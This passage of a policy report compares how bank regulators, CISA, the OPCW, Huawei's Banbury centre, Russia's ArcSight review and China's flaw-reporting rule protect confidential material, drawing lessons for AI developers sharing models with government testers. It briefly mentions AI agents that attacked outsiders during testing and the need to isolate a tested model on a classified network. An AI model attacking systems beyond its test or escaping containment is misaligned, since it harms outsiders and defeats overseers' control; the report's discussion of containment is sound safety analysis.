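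The three regulators also promised to notify banks of a breach within 72 hours, but the 72 hours begin only once the agency has a reasonable basis to believe that a compromise has occurred "and determines the banks affected". In mid-April 2025, two months after the email breach came to light, the OCC was still trying to determine which banks were affected, so under the new promise its 72 hours might not have started by then.

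Banks also cannot enforce the promise, because the statement creates no legal rights against the agencies. Executive Order 14409 ends with a similar clause. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) contrasts the unenforceable promise with the banks' own 36-hour duty, which is a binding rule. The American Bankers Association was more positive. Its cybersecurity chief, Paul Benda, called the changes "meaningful progress", particularly the effort to keep sensitive information on banks' own systems where possible (ABA Banking Journal, *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information*, 2026).

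SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), an industry proposal, goes further. It asks regulators to make bank-controlled access the default for most sensitive material, through a bank-run application that records every view, a shared screen, or a visit. This would cover banks' AI models and the records of how they tested them, among other things. If a file has to leave the bank, the two sides should first agree in writing where the regulator will store it, who can open it, how long the regulator will keep it and how it will dispose of it. Few AI developers could give this much detail about their own arrangements with governments.

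Some of SIFMA's other requests are harder to justify. It wants banks to keep their penetration-test results and detailed network diagrams to themselves, and to share other security information orally wherever possible. Banks have reasons other than the risk of hacking to keep a failed security test from a regulator. An examiner who only hears a briefing can't compare it with the test results, and has little evidence if the bank later disputes what was said. Examiners could avoid most of the risk of theft and still see the evidence by reading the results on the bank's computer.

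The volume of requests is a fairer complaint. According to the trade associations' 2025 letter, banks received about 100 requests for information before a typical examination and another 75 to 100 during it, and a quarter duplicated other agencies' requests. Each duplicate creates another copy that could be stolen, and usually gives the government as a whole no new information.

### The intruder at CISA's chemical-security tool

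Chemical plants used CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a website, to send the government information under an anti-terrorism programme. It held questionnaires on the types and quantities of dangerous chemicals at each site, assessments of how terrorists might attack the site, and its security plan. It also held the names and birth dates of workers the plants had submitted for checks against a terrorist watchlist.

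Remote users reached the system through a gateway made by Ivanti. On 10 January 2024, Ivanti disclosed that hackers were exploiting two flaws in the product. On 19 January, CISA ordered civilian agencies to apply a temporary fix within three days. An intruder was on CISA's own gateway from 23 to 26 January. It is unclear whether CISA had applied the fix in time. Attackers learned to get around the fix, and on 31 January CISA told agencies to disconnect the devices.

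The intruder installed a web shell, a hidden page for running commands on a machine remotely, and used it several times over two days. CISA spotted suspicious activity on 26 January, took the system offline and began an investigation. It found no evidence that the intruder had got beyond the gateway or copied any data.

Encryption probably helped CISA. The agency had encrypted everything in the tool with AES-256, a standard that nobody is known to have broken, and had kept the keys where someone with the intruder's kind of access could not reach them. Encrypting stored email in the same way would not have helped the OCC, because the hacker used an administrator account, for which the system decrypts messages automatically. How well encryption protects data depends on whether the part of the system that an attacker is likely to reach first can also get at the keys.

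Even so, CISA could not rule out that the intruder had seen some of the questionnaires, assessments, plans, workers' details and user accounts. Finding no trace of theft doesn't prove that none happened, especially on a device where the intruder could run commands. Users also sent their passwords through the gateway, so CISA advised anyone who had reused their password elsewhere to change it.

CISA notified the chemical companies in June 2024, about five months after it found the intruder. It could not write to the workers because the programme had never collected their contact details, so it asked the plants to tell them. Collecting less data made the warning harder to deliver, although it is normally good for security. An agency that receives AI incident reports could avoid this problem by keeping an up-to-date security contact at each developer.

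Congress had also let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. By the time of the intrusion, CISA had kept the plants' files for almost six months without being able to enforce the rules under which it had collected them. It had some reason to keep them, as Congress might have revived the programme and federal law restricts the destruction of government records. But keeping them exposed the plants to a risk, with little benefit to the public. CAISI, whose future is uncertain, could end up in the same position with developers' test results.

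### Legal labels for industry secrets

Most of the chemical plants' files were chemical-terrorism vulnerability information, a legal category for unclassified material that would help someone attack a chemical site. Only people with training and a specific need to know can see it. The public can't obtain it through records requests, and anyone who discloses it improperly can face a penalty.

Two similar categories cover other industries. Protected critical infrastructure information is security information that the owners of power lines, pipelines and similar assets give the government voluntarily. Regulators can't use it against the owners, and a federal employee who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year. Safeguards information describes the guards, alarms and defences at nuclear sites. It is also unclassified, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for it come closest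 to those for classified documents.

| Category | Who may see it | What its rules require of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information | Trained people who need to know | Reasonable steps to safeguard it |
| Protected critical infrastructure information | Trained people who need to know | Compliance with general federal security law |
| Safeguards information (nuclear) | People who need to know and have passed a background check | No connection to any network open to people without that access, and encryption when sent outside |

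None of the penalties would have deterred the intruder at CISA, who had already committed a serious crime by breaking in. The training and need-to-know rules applied to people who logged in as themselves, but a flaw in the gateway let the intruder in without doing so. The legal label could only stop officials from releasing the files.

The nuclear rules would have made this attack much harder, because a computer cut off from outside networks has no internet gateway to break into. CISA could hardly have applied them to chemical sites, because the roughly 3,200 high-risk sites in its programme, many of them small businesses, needed a practical way to submit forms online. The United States has only a few dozen nuclear power plants, so their regulator can use more cumbersome methods. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, so a rule that their most sensitive documents stay on isolated machines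 would inconvenience perhaps a dozen companies and the officials who read their files.

### The intrusions of 2026

Hackers have since become able to automate more of their work, which makes federal networks easier to attack in at least that respect. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, relays a *New York Times* report of 4 December that US officials now think China-linked hackers probably carried out a recent series of federal break-ins, including some at systems that the CIA and the FBI use. Some officials and experts also thought the same hackers had probably got into the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country search.

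The hackers used Artex, the AI tool that investigators also linked to the attack on the European Commission. A Chinese engineer released it for defenders in the summer of 2026, and others adapted it. Its agents typically launch many attacks on a target's known, unpatched flaws. The engineer withdrew the code in October, but copies are still circulating. Officials said AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession.

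It was not clear how significant the breaches were, and China was probably, but not certainly, behind them. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds offensive cyber tools, pointed out that attackers who move this fast give up some stealth and depth. The OCC's intruder, by contrast, was quiet enough to last 20 months. An agency holding AI secrets has to prepare for both kinds of attack. Fast patching helps most against tools like Artex, but it does little about a stolen administrator account.

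Former officials interviewed in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said that old systems and contractors remain weak points, and that agencies' own use of AI is a newer one.

Hackers have already broken into several of the bodies that handle AI developers' material. The Treasury, which helped to set up the model review, revealed in December 2024 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had got in through a supplier and reached unclassified documents and the computer of the then secretary, Janet Yellen. This was separate from the breach at the OCC, a Treasury bureau. In 2023, hackers based in China read the emails of Gina Raimondo, then secretary of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. They forged logins with a Microsoft signing key they had obtained, so Commerce's passwords could not keep them out. Microsoft alerted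 both Commerce and the OCC to their breaches.

### What auditors have found

Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside federal agencies, look for such weaknesses before hackers use them. Their recent work on bank regulators is the most relevant to who can open a developer's files. The Federal Reserve's examiners record their supervision of the largest banks in a system called OASIS. CIGFO's *Annual Report of the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight* (2026) summarises a February 2026 review, which found that users could see more sensitive information than their assignments seemed to warrant, contrary to the Federal Reserve's own policy. The inspector general wanted this fixed before doing any further work on the system.

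An earlier review found much the same problems at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had suffered a breach in 2023. According to the trade associations' letter, the review concluded that the bureau did not properly limit access to confidential information about companies and had no defined process for telling them about a breach. Both agencies already had a rule that only people with a need to know should see the files, but their systems did not enforce it. At each agency, it took an outsider with the power to inspect the settings to discover this.

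In 2022 a team working for the Commerce Department's inspector general staged an attack from inside the network of the Census Bureau, which is part of Commerce, and took over an administrator account without the bureau noticing. CAISI is in a different part of the department, NIST, which manages its own systems, and much may have changed since then. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the systems that hold AI material would perform, but it is a reason to test them. Staging the same kind of attack on CAISI's own test environment and sharing the results with developers would be more informative than another department-wide review.

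### Classified systems and the limits of these cases

The agencies reviewing frontier models may store them somewhere much better protected than an email account. The August 2026 framework reportedly provides for high-security storage, and the NSA has classified networks that are separate from the public internet. The OCC and CISA intrusions both involved unclassified systems that could be reached from outside, so they are very little evidence of how often hostile states get into classified systems.

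A classified network that is separated from the internet can still be infected or leak secrets. In 2008, malicious software on a USB drive spread to the US military's classified networks. In 2023, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who had used his legitimate access to copy secret documents and post them in an online chat group. Insiders and items that people carry in are probably the main risks to a classified AI test environment, and the failures at the OCC and CISA were of a different kind.

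Classified systems have ordinary software flaws as well. On 23 June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had identified vulnerabilities in them (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The official described the model finding flaws, not exploiting them to break in. Defenders also benefit from finding flaws first, because they can then fix them. An outside attacker who knew about the same flaws would still need a way onto the network.

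A model being tested on a classified network would already be inside it. If the model were as good at finding flaws as Mythos and behaved like the UK AISI agents that attacked outsiders in July 2026, the separation that keeps hackers out would help contain it but would not protect other files on the network. The test machines would also need to be isolated from the rest of the classified system.

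It is hard for outsiders to judge how well government security works in practice. The OCC had to notify Congress about its breach and published its letter to banks, and CISA wrote to thousands of chemical plants about its own. But the government can keep a breach of a classified system secret for years, so the small number of known cases is only weak evidence that such breaches are rare. A developer deciding whether to hand over a model would need to learn about these breaches another way, perhaps through a briefing for its staff with security clearances.

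## How chemical weapons inspectors protect industrial secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has collected industrial secrets from around the world since 1997, and it publishes most of its rules for protecting them. It enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that lets its inspectors into private factories because some ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons. An inspector who checks that a factory isn't making nerve gas may also learn how it makes its legitimate products. This was already a concern while governments were negotiating the treaty. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) examined how earlier arms-control agreements had protected secrets.

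The main protections are in the treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* and in the OPCW's more detailed policy on confidentiality (2017).

### From a factory's declaration to the archive

Suppose a British company makes two tonnes a year of a toxic chemical with few commercial uses. According to the UK government's guide for factories, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), making more than one tonne of some such chemicals makes a site subject to inspection. The company declares its production to a British ministry, which reports to the OPCW. The declaration does not describe the manufacturing process, so inspectors arrive knowing little or nothing about it. This fits the annex's first rule, which lets the OPCW require only the minimum information it needs.

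British officials choose one of three classification levels for the declaration. Leaking "OPCW Restricted" material would harm a country, a company or the treaty. Leaking "OPCW Protected" material may do substantial damage, and leaking "OPCW Highly Protected" material would do serious damage. The level determines how staff must store and handle the document, and a separate decision determines who can read it. The OPCW can't lower the level without the British government's written consent. The company can't block such a change, so it depends on the ministry to choose the right level.

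Until 2014 the only authorised way to deliver a classified declaration was by hand. Under the OPCW's (2008) procedure for governments, a diplomat made an appointment, went to room B.12 of the headquarters, showed an identity card to two staff members and received a signed receipt. A secure procedure that is too inconvenient can drive people to insecure ones. Diplomatic pouches were slow, and the OPCW acknowledged in *Secure Information Exchange (SIX)* (2014) that confidential material occasionally came by post or plain email instead.

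The electronic replacement, called SIX, requires the sender to sign and encrypt each file. Only the recipient's private key can decrypt it, so an intruder who broke into only the portal could not read the files. Each government can name up to four users, and the system logs everything they do. Under the terms in the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025), the OPCW is responsible for a file as soon as a government uploads it. Either side "may be held liable" for an unauthorised disclosure, but the same terms rule out any claim against the OPCW for losses arising from the system. By 21 April 2026, the OPCW had received 72 declarations on the previous year's activities, 42 of them through SIX, according to its *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026).

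At headquarters, staff must file information about a factory under a code, so that anyone who finds a stray record can't easily tell which site it describes. Access to confidential files depends on a person's job description, which specifies what they need to see, rather than on their rank. Highly Protected material also requires written permission in each case. Copying it normally requires the consent of a second, senior person, and staff must number every copy. The OPCW must also give a government at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that country.

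Employees sign individual secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. The annex's ban on disclosure has no end date, so a former inspector who discloses confidential information in the sixth year still breaks the treaty's rules, even though the agreement has expired.

The weakest point is probably the sharing of declarations with other countries. Every member country wants to check that the others are complying, so the annex requires the OPCW to provide declarations to them routinely. Twice in 2025, it used SIX to send redacted declarations to 35 countries. Recipients must protect the material according to its classification and, if asked, explain how they handle it and name the people who have received it. But the OPCW's policy gives it no right to inspect their computers. A redacted version of our British company's declaration could therefore end up on dozens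 of government networks that neither the company nor the OPCW has examined.

The original may stay in the archive indefinitely. Its classification never expires unless British officials set an end date, and the policy has no deadline for destroying it.

### What inspectors can see and take away

A factory like this one gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which can last up to 96 hours. Two to four inspectors usually come, and British officials accompany them throughout. The inspectors work from a room that they lock and seal whenever they leave it. Site plans, photographs and process diagrams can stay locked up at the factory, out of the OPCW's custody. American bank regulators did not agree to consider a similar arrangement for banks' network diagrams until July 2026.

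Managed access goes further by letting a site hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty's Verification Annex lists ways to do this during a challenge inspection, which one country can demand of another at 12 hours' notice. The site may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or have inspectors choose a limited number of rooms at random to inspect. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way.

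Suppose inspectors suspect that a reactor has made an ingredient of sarin, and the company wants to keep the reactor's settings secret. The company could cover the control panel and let the inspectors test residue from the pipes for listed chemicals only. They would learn whether the residue contained the ingredient without learning the company's recipe.

A government can't use confidentiality to conceal a violation, or to remove a preliminary finding that the inspectors still consider relevant after full consultation. It is uncertain how well this balance would work in a serious dispute because, according to the British guide, no country had yet requested a challenge inspection, and Britain and some other countries had only practised them. Routine inspections are an easier test of managed access, because they mainly check what a site has already had to declare.

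Samples need particular care because a chemist can learn far more from them than whether they contain a banned substance. The OPCW lists samples and their test results as Highly Protected. Outside laboratories that analyse the samples must sign secrecy agreements and must destroy them or return them to the OPCW afterwards, with notice to the inspected country.

Under the OPCW's policy, even dust on an inspector's jacket counts as information, because somebody could analyse it later. Inspectors may therefore have to change clothes, clean their instruments or, as a last resort, leave equipment behind. The inspected country gets a list and copies of what the inspectors collect, and information it considers confidential may leave the site only if the country gets a copy or consents. After a breach, the country would know much of what the OPCW had taken. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency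 lacked a comparable record of what was in its hacked mailboxes.

### Investigations, immunity and disputes

The OPCW's Director-General must investigate on learning of a reasonable possibility that confidential information has been disclosed without authorization. Once the Director-General decides to proceed, the policy calls for immediate written notice to any country involved, which is sooner than the American bank regulators' 72-hour promise would require. However, the notice goes to governments, and the policy leaves it to them to tell the companies.

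An employee who breaks the rules faces discipline, and a former employee can lose money from the OPCW's retirement fund. Prosecution is harder because international officials have immunity from national courts for their official acts. The Director-General can waive that immunity for a serious breach, once an investigation has identified who was responsible and found that the breach caused damage. Even then, a national court can try the case only if it has jurisdiction and a law that covers the breach.

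If a country and the OPCW disagree about a breach, they can go to the Confidentiality Commission. It has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regions. Governments nominate them, but they serve in a personal capacity. The commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it issues a report with non-binding recommendations. It can make a binding decision only between two countries that have both agreed to one. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) shows that the commission was still meeting regularly last year. A company can't bring a case, and under the annex the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. A company whose secrets leaked would therefore have to rely on its government to seek a remedy.

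The OPCW's best-known leak came from inside the organization and concerned its own work. In May 2019, a website published an engineering assessment of two cylinders from Douma, a Syrian town where the OPCW was investigating a suspected chemical attack. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) records that the Director-General opened an investigation that July. According to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW’s Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties*, the investigation found that two former officials had disclosed highly protected information to people with no need to know it.

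That finding may have been at least partly overturned. *'Highly Protected'*, a Transcend Media Service article highly critical of the OPCW, reports that an international labour tribunal later awarded one of the two men damages and told the organisation to withdraw its decision against him. Both men had disputed how the OPCW handled the Douma evidence. Secrecy rules can therefore be used against people in a dispute over whether an agency has suppressed a safety finding, and an AI testing body would need a protected way for its staff to raise such concerns.

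### The classified network and its auditors

The OPCW keeps confidential data on a separate "classified computer network". Its policy requires controlled access to the servers, storage and communication lines, supervised repairs, and regular audits of who has opened which files. The policy also requires protection against unauthorised access from outside, but does not require the network to be physically disconnected from the internet. The technical specifications are in internal directives, so outsiders can't compare them with a standard such as the moderate security level that American law sets for cyber incident reports.

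The Office of Internal Oversight audits the confidentiality rules and must be separate from the units that carry them out. This is better than letting the security office check itself, but the oversight office is still part of the organisation. The Director-General passes its annual report to member countries and can add comments (OPCW, 2021). The Director-General must also report every year on any losses and breaches.

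### The car outside the headquarters

On 10 April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. They rented a car and, on 13 April, parked it at a hotel next to the OPCW with its boot facing the building. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, the boot contained equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wifi, identifying its users and intercepting their logins, with an antenna hidden under a jacket. One officer also had a backpack containing more antennas, signal repeaters and a "wifi pineapple", a device that can imitate a trusted network.

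Dutch military intelligence had noticed the men on 11 April during its regular counter-intelligence work. Information from a partner service helped it work out that they were preparing to hack a network from close by, and by 12 April it knew that their target was the OPCW. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* credits British services and the Netherlands' civilian intelligence service with helping. Dutch officers intervened at 4.45 on the Friday afternoon, while the equipment was running. They escorted the four men out of the country that day and kept the equipment.

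The Dutch account does not specify what the Russians hoped to steal, or whether the wifi could have led them to the classified network. The OPCW was then dealing with the suspected attack in Douma and the nerve-agent poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. Those cases were a more likely reason for the operation than a factory's production figures. But stolen logins could also have exposed other files, so the agency's other work may put a company's secrets in danger.

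The men had also bought train tickets to Switzerland for the following Tuesday, and one had researched a laboratory at Spiez that analyses samples for the OPCW. An attacker who can't get into the main holder of sensitive material can target another organisation that receives some of it.

The published account credits counter-intelligence with stopping the operation. Classification labels and secrecy agreements don't prevent someone with an antenna in a car park from attacking a wifi network. A government AI tester who logs in to an unreleased model over office wifi could be vulnerable to the same method, even if the weights stay with the developer. Wired connections and logins that require a physical security key would make the attack much harder.

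### The nuclear agency's shorter clause

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a similar problem when it inspects nuclear sites. Article 15 of its Model Additional Protocol, a 1997 template for agreements that give inspectors wider access, requires a "stringent regime" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The regime must cover information handling, staff employment conditions and breaches, and the agency's governing board must approve it and review it periodically. Article 7 provides for managed access, for purposes that include protecting commercially sensitive information.

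Article 15 leaves nearly all the detail to the IAEA, whereas the chemical weapons treaty itself contains rules on storage, staff clearances and what inspectors may remove. This makes the IAEA's protections easier to update, but also easier to weaken. For AI, where technical methods change every few months, it would make sense to put lasting duties, such as holding as little sensitive material as possible, in the law and leave the choice of encryption to rules that an agency can revise.

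### Which protections would work for AI

Many of the OPCW's protections would work well for a developer's documents. Officials could read a security plan at the company's offices, give the company a list of everything they take away, and number any copies. Telling developers in advance who will have access would also help, but the notice period would have to change. In the American pre-release review, 30 days' notice of each new tester could use up the government's whole access period unless the agency supplied the names before that period began.

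Coded storage would give AI developers less protection. It can hide the identity of one chemical plant among thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the technical details in an incident report could easily reveal which one wrote it.

Model weights are a much harder case. Somebody who steals a chemical declaration learns what a plant makes and how much, but would still need equipment, ingredients and skilled workers to compete with it, whereas somebody who steals weights has the product itself. Redaction can't make weights safe to circulate while leaving them useful. An agency that took custody of weights under the OPCW's rules would therefore rely on protections designed for less damaging thefts.

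Managed access keeps the secret on site and lets inspectors take away an answer, and that approach suits model weights better. But a developer can't cover the sensitive part of a model the way a factory covers a control panel, because the same weights produce both harmless and dangerous behaviour. The developer would have to restrict what testers can do with the model and which results they can take away. Hardware such as a secure enclave might enforce those restrictions.

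Similar restrictions could make AI testing less effective. Chemical inspectors have a list of substances to look for, so a yes-or-no result can be enough. AI testers are often looking for abilities that nobody has listed yet, and they could miss them if they can only ask questions agreed in advance. Chemical inspectors can also take a sample from the pipe themselves, whereas testers working remotely need some proof that the model answering them is the one the developer intends to release.

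## Source code and software flaws disclosed to governments

Telecoms has long faced the problem of proving that a company has shown inspectors its real product. In November 2010 Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer that supplies equipment for British phone and broadband networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. It was set up so that specialists could search that equipment for security flaws, and they could read Huawei's source code, the human-readable text from which software is built. Russia and China have obtained similar secrets from foreign companies on very different terms.

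### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Huawei employed the centre's staff of about 40. In 2013 a parliamentary committee doubted that they could be independent and recommended that GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, employ them instead. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, rejected the idea. Huawei employees could see all the code and talk to the engineers who designed it, whereas outsiders would run into Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers. The arrangement also meant that the British government didn't need its own copy of the code.

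Darroch recommended stronger supervision instead. GCHQ took the lead in choosing the centre's senior managers. From 2014 the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired an oversight board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, but GCHQ had the final say. All permanent staff needed the level of security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and recruits worked under escort until they got it, typically for six months. One recruit failed the vetting in 2018 and had to leave.

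Each year the accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre through its budget, hiring or supply of equipment. These checks found some weaknesses. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that Huawei was late in renewing the letter authorising the centre's director to manage its money and staff. A contractual matter had also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

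When the centre moved in 2018, both sides had to accept the new premises. Government security teams assessed them, and Huawei's headquarters separately approved them for holding all its source code. However, Ernst & Young's audit excluded physical access to the site and access to its computers, so it did not show whether the code stayed secure after the move. No published AI rule gives a developer a say like Huawei's over where a government keeps the developer's material.

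The reviewers' findings often embarrassed their employer, Huawei. In 2018 they completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred flaws and other issues to British network operators. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes base-station software that contained 70 full copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies but still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had interfered. The board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

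The next year's report described a flaw of "national significance", according to Converge Digest. Huawei fixed everything the centre reported in 2020, but the board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's software quality that year. The government has published no annual report since 2021, as Total Telecom notes, so outsiders can no longer follow the centre's work.

### Build equivalence, and matching a tested model to a released one

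Reading source code is useful only if the equipment runs that code. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a device runs, which is much harder for people to read. The centre therefore planned to compile Huawei's source code itself and check that the result was equivalent to the binary Huawei had released. If it wasn't, British networks might be running code that its reviewers hadn't examined.

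For years Huawei's methods made this test of build equivalence nearly impossible. Some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same source code. Its build machines held leftovers from earlier jobs, and the centre could not easily recreate many of the set-ups. Of the four pilot products Huawei supplied for comparison, only one had a repeatable build by early 2019, and British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions they did not have. More than eight years after the centre opened, the board still could not be confident that the reviewers had read the code in use.

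In 2020 Huawei finally delivered eight builds that the NCSC could link to their source code, and promised to do the same for all the network products it sold in Britain from that December. The board had pointed out that matching a build to its source code does not show whether the code is secure.

A government that tests an AI model has to establish that the public will get the same model. Part of this should be easier than it was for Huawei's equipment, because testers mostly study how a finished model behaves and don't have to rebuild it from its training data. If they have access to the weights file, they can run it through a hash function, which calculates a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number. They could then keep the fingerprint instead of the weights and compare it with the released model's fingerprint.

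However, developers often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. A developer can also alter a model's behaviour without changing the fingerprint, by changing its filters or standing instructions, which are separate from the weights. A version with reduced safeguards differs from the public one by design. A tester with only remote access never sees the file, so a dishonest developer could send the right fingerprint while running a different model.

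The NCSC's test for Huawei allowed differences that were easy to explain. This standard would suit AI better than requiring an exact match. A developer could list every change it made after the government's tests, and the testers could repeat any tests those changes might affect. The testers would still need a way to check that the list was complete.

### The Russian review of ArcSight

Britain was inspecting equipment in its own networks, but in 2016 Russia was allowed to inspect software that protected the American military's networks. The software, ArcSight, was then owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). It collects records of activity across a network and alerts analysts to signs of an attack. The US Army, Navy and Air Force all used it, including on a network for classified information.

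HPE also wanted to sell ArcSight to Russian state bodies. To do so, it needed a certificate from FSTEC, a Russian defence agency, so it let Echelon, a Russian testing company, examine the source code. According to a Reuters investigation that Fortune published as *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017), Echelon had close ties to the Russian military and was an official tester for the FSB, a Russian spy agency.

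HPE said such reviews took place at one of its research centres outside Russia, under close supervision, and that no code could leave the building. These rules resemble the managed access that chemical weapons inspectors accept, and they should stop reviewers from taking a copy, but reviewers can still remember the flaws they find. Echelon's directors wrote in 2014 that the company had found flaws in half the software it reviewed. Six former US intelligence officials, along with former ArcSight employees and independent experts, said the review could help Russia find weaknesses in ArcSight, and possibly help attackers hide an attack from the US military.

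Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, said he had to report any flaws to the Russian government, but that he did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission. HPE said the review found no "backdoor vulnerabilities", meaning hidden ways in. That doesn't rule out Echelon having found ordinary programming mistakes, which an attacker could also use.

Nobody Reuters interviewed knew of any hack that the review had made possible. Alan Paller, founder of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, noted that an attacker would still have to get past firewalls and other defences to reach the military's systems. The lack of a known attack is only mildly reassuring, because a spy agency that could silence an alarm system would try to keep that secret.

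HPE did not tell the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks about Russia's review of ArcSight's source code, and military contracts did not specifically require it to. The agency had not asked for a source-code review before buying ArcSight, so Russia's testers may have studied the code more closely than the Pentagon had. Some companies, including the security firm Symantec, avoided the problem by refusing such reviews, while Cisco and SAP accepted them. A government that relies on an AI model would similarly want to know which other governments have inspected it.

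### China's 48-hour rule

HPE could have given up its Russian sales and kept its code private. Companies have less choice under China's rules on software flaws, which took effect on 1 September 2021 (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). Companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Independent researchers may not publish a flaw before it is fixed, unless they coordinate with the product's maker and the ministry. Unlike the EU's reporting platform, the Chinese ministry also receives reports of flaws that no attacker has used yet, which are more valuable to a hacker.

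*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, traces where these flaw reports can go. The rules oblige the ministry to share them with China's national cyber-response team. That team runs a database whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (a Chinese intelligence agency) and a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

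This is good evidence that state security can get the reports, because it comes largely from the rules themselves and from published lists of partners. The evidence that Chinese hackers use the reports is weaker. Cary and Del Rosso did not trace any report from a company to an attack. Their argument that organisations with hacking missions would be "negligent" not to use what they can see is plausible, but it is an inference.

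They also found that the response team's public database of flaws in industrial control systems listed a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had been telling manufacturers about such flaws, more should have appeared in the database once the manufacturers fixed them. At least one foreign company that obeyed the rule said it was not hearing about flaws that others had found in its products. This suggests that the ministry withholds reports, though not necessarily that anyone uses them in attacks. American policy may also have reduced the number of flaws that reach manufacturers. As Cary and Del Rosso note, the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) found that certain Chinese companies reported far fewer flaws after the United States put them on a trade blacklist.

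Four years before the 48-hour rule, Moriuchi and Ladd (2017), of the security company Recorded Future, found evidence that state security probably assessed serious flaws for use in its own operations before publishing them. Their research concerned a different database, which state security runs itself, but it suggests what state security might do with such material.

Microsoft (2022) reported that hackers based in China had used more zero-days (flaws unknown to the product's maker) in the year after the rule took effect, and called the rule a "likely" cause. Its five examples give this only limited support. SolarWinds, a software company, announced one in July 2021, before the rule applied, and another became public five days after it took effect. A third was revealed at a Chinese hacking contest that October, and attackers were using it within days, so they could have learned of it there.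 The timing of the other two fits the theory but does not show that either passed through the ministry's database. Risky Biz News, a security newsletter, wrote that nobody had found solid evidence for the theory.

China's foreign ministry says the rules are meant to prevent leaks of information about flaws, and that they explicitly support reporting flaws directly to manufacturers, including foreign ones (Insurance Journal, 2025).

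### Microsoft's limits on early warnings

Microsoft has had to decide how much to share with companies subject to this rule. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws shortly before the fixes come out, so they can protect their customers sooner. Members sign non-disclosure agreements, but Microsoft announced in *MAPP Update* (2012) that it had expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its agreement. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking flaws in its Exchange email software before a worldwide hacking campaign.

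In July 2025 hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into more than 400 organisations, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored groups. It had told members about the flaws on three dates between 24 June and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro thought a leak by a member was the most likely explanation. Microsoft investigated but said only that there were "multiple working theories".

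Microsoft tightened the programme anyway. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reported that members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government would no longer get proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. Instead, they would get a general written description when the fix came out. Under Microsoft's current published rules, they get general information six hours before the fix, while trusted members elsewhere can get guidance five days ahead. The member list on Microsoft's website still includes Alibaba and Baidu, so Chinese companies have not lost access altogether.

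Microsoft also now requires applicants to disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties. AI developers could ask the same of a government agency or outside tester, since even a recipient that intends to keep information secret may be legally required to share it.

### Recipients that also run offensive operations

The three arrangements differ in where the recipient sees the material, who keeps it and who chooses the people with access.

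| | Huawei centre | ArcSight review | China's 48-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
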